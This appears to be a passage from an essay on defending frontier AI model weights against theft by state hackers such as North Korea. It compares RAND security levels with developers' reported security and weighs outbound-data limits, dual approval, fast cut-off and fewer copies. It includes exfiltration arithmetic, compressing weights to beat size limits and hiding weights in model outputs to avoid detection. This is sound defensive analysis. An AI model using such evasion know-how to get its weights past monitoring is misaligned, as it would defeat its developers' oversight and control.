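The five security levels match these categories. For example, a system at security level 3 (SL3) can probably stop attackers up to OC3, and one at SL4 can probably stop most OC4 operations. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought that nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 attacker. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

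The definitions don't name countries, so placing North Korea requires some judgement. It has enough money for OC4 operations. RAND cites a 2015 estimate that North Korea spent $400 million to $800 million on its cyber operations, and the Bybit theft alone would have paid for dozens of OC4 operations. Its cyber force has about 8,400 people, so it can also spare 100 for a year.

North Korea is weaker in some of the other resources that OC4 attackers have, such as the ability to intercept communications abroad or send agents into an office in San Francisco, but it has more resources than criminals do. In 2024, Microsoft caught Citrine Sleet, a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency, exploiting a zero-day (a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about) in web browsers. North Korea therefore probably belongs in the lower part of OC4, and nothing in its heists suggests OC5.

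An OC3 attacker could use many of the heist methods. Ten skilled people could run a fake company, interview an engineer and infect his computer. A developer that had fully reached SL3 should therefore be able to stop many attacks like the Binance operation, though not everything North Korea could do if it made stealing weights a priority.

### What developers and reviewers say about current security

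In May 2025 Anthropic described the measures it had adopted to protect its weights from non-state attackers. They included limits on outgoing data, control over the software on employees' computers and a rule that two people must approve certain actions. Its policy also covered some state-sponsored hackers, but only those using broad, untargeted techniques. North Korea's fake interviews are hard to classify under this policy because they target particular people but use well-known tricks.

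Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out a similar plan. It recommends that programs reach a model only through a narrow, well-defended interface, and that developers look for signs of weights leaving their systems. It is a research agenda, so it doesn't show how well Google protected its own models.

Anthropic later called for more protection across the industry. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the February 2026 version of the company's safety policy names SL4 in its recommendations to developers and also recommends protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

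Developers have not reached that level. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, said neither was "even fully" at SL3.

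Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is fair, because an outside reviewer cannot see how well the company has set up its defences. But Anthropic's own risk report from August supports the general conclusion. According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described skilled insiders and state attackers using new chains of zero-days as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no other frontier developer met that standard either.

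The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. If North Korea belongs in OC4, these companies are about one level short of the security they need to stop it reliably.

AI developers are trying to improve their security. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that they have been recruiting former intelligence staff, and OpenAI is said to have hired from the CIA. These recruits should know how spies approach employees. But RAND expected some of the higher-level security measures to take years to put in place, partly because they change how companies build data centres.

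### Whether anyone would notice

Copying the weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer might discover a theft only if it found traces of the intruders or the outgoing data, or if a copy turned up elsewhere.

North Korea is not known to have stolen model weights, but that is only weak evidence that it hasn't. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

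Hackers who also hoped to copy the developer's next model would have a reason to stay hidden after the theft, so North Korea's willingness to be seen emptying a cryptocurrency wallet is weak evidence of whether it would copy weights openly.

Avoiding notice may barely slow a thief down if nobody measures outgoing traffic. If a data centre normally sends out 10 gigabits per second, a thief using 1% of that could copy 2 terabytes in under two days. If the developer limits the connection to 10 megabits per second, a thief using 10% of that limit to avoid notice would need 185 days, about twice as long as the best closed models currently stay ahead of free ones. Under a tight limit, the thief must therefore choose between a faster copy that somebody may notice and a slower one that may be out of date when it is complete.

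### Limits on volume

A developer that cannot count on fear of exposure to deter thieves needs defences that work whether or not anyone finds out who is responsible, such as limits on outgoing data. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends building these limits into the hardware around the machines that hold the weights, so that they still work if hackers take over the software or nobody detects the theft.

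But a popular service has a lot of legitimate data to send. Each active user needs roughly 3,800 bits per second, at the 118 tokens a second that one K3 set-up can give a user and about 4 bytes per token. A 10-megabit connection could therefore serve about 2,600 people at once. A service with a million simultaneous users would need 3.8 gigabits per second, enough to copy out 2 terabytes in 71 minutes. It could divide its users among several hundred groups of machines, each with its own small limit, but it would also have to monitor the total.

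RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly disturb customers, while others thought they would seriously harm legitimate use and still not work.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) offers a partial answer. Ordinary text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer that compresses its model's answers can set a tighter limit on outgoing data without sending customers less text. The developer could also have a weaker model write the replies, consulting the most capable models only through questions they can answer in a few bits. However, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that thieves can compress weights too, so a limit based on the full file size may be too loose.

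No practical limit on the volume of outbound data would prevent every theft. Somebody could carry the weights out of the building on a storage device, or copy some of what makes the model valuable by training another model on its ordinary answers.

### Independent approval

If a second person must approve any access to the weights, deceiving one engineer is not enough to steal them. Anthropic already requires this for some actions, and RAND includes it among the measures for SL3.

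But a second approver would be as useless as Bybit's extra signers if he only read the request's description and the hackers could change it. He would need to use a separate system to check where the data was going and how much was being sent. Even then, people who approve dozens of harmless requests a week may stop reading them.

Approvals by machine need the same independence, since Binance's signing machines all accepted orders from one compromised source.

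### Fast interruption

A developer can also cut the connection while the weights are being copied. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that developers prepare to revoke access quickly and that servers send messages only in reply to incoming requests. It also proposes checking that the model could have produced the answers a server sends, which would make it harder to hide pieces of the weights in them.

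None of this helps if nobody notices the attack in time, or if staff have to work out how to shut the hackers out while it is happening, as at Binance. An AI developer could avoid that delay by practising the response beforehand, or by letting an automatic system cut the connection.

An automatic cut-off triggered by a false alarm would interrupt a service that many businesses depend on. After a few false alarms, managers might be tempted to make the system less sensitive. RAND's SL5 calls for putting security well ahead of keeping the service running, which few companies competing for customers would find easy.

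### Fewer copies

Every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another chance to steal them, and even the best defences around one copy don't protect another forgotten on a laptop. From SL2 upwards, RAND therefore recommends keeping copies on a small number of closely watched systems.

Two early leaks support this advice. In 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online within days after Meta shared them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Neither leak required a break-in, because the developers had already given the weights to outsiders.

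A company that serves millions of people needs copies of its model weights in several data centres, some of them owned by cloud providers, and its researchers need to work with the model. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some said that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

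RAND suggests letting staff use the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult. More people could then work with a model without being able to copy it. A hacker who took over one of their accounts could query the model but would still need another way to steal the weights.
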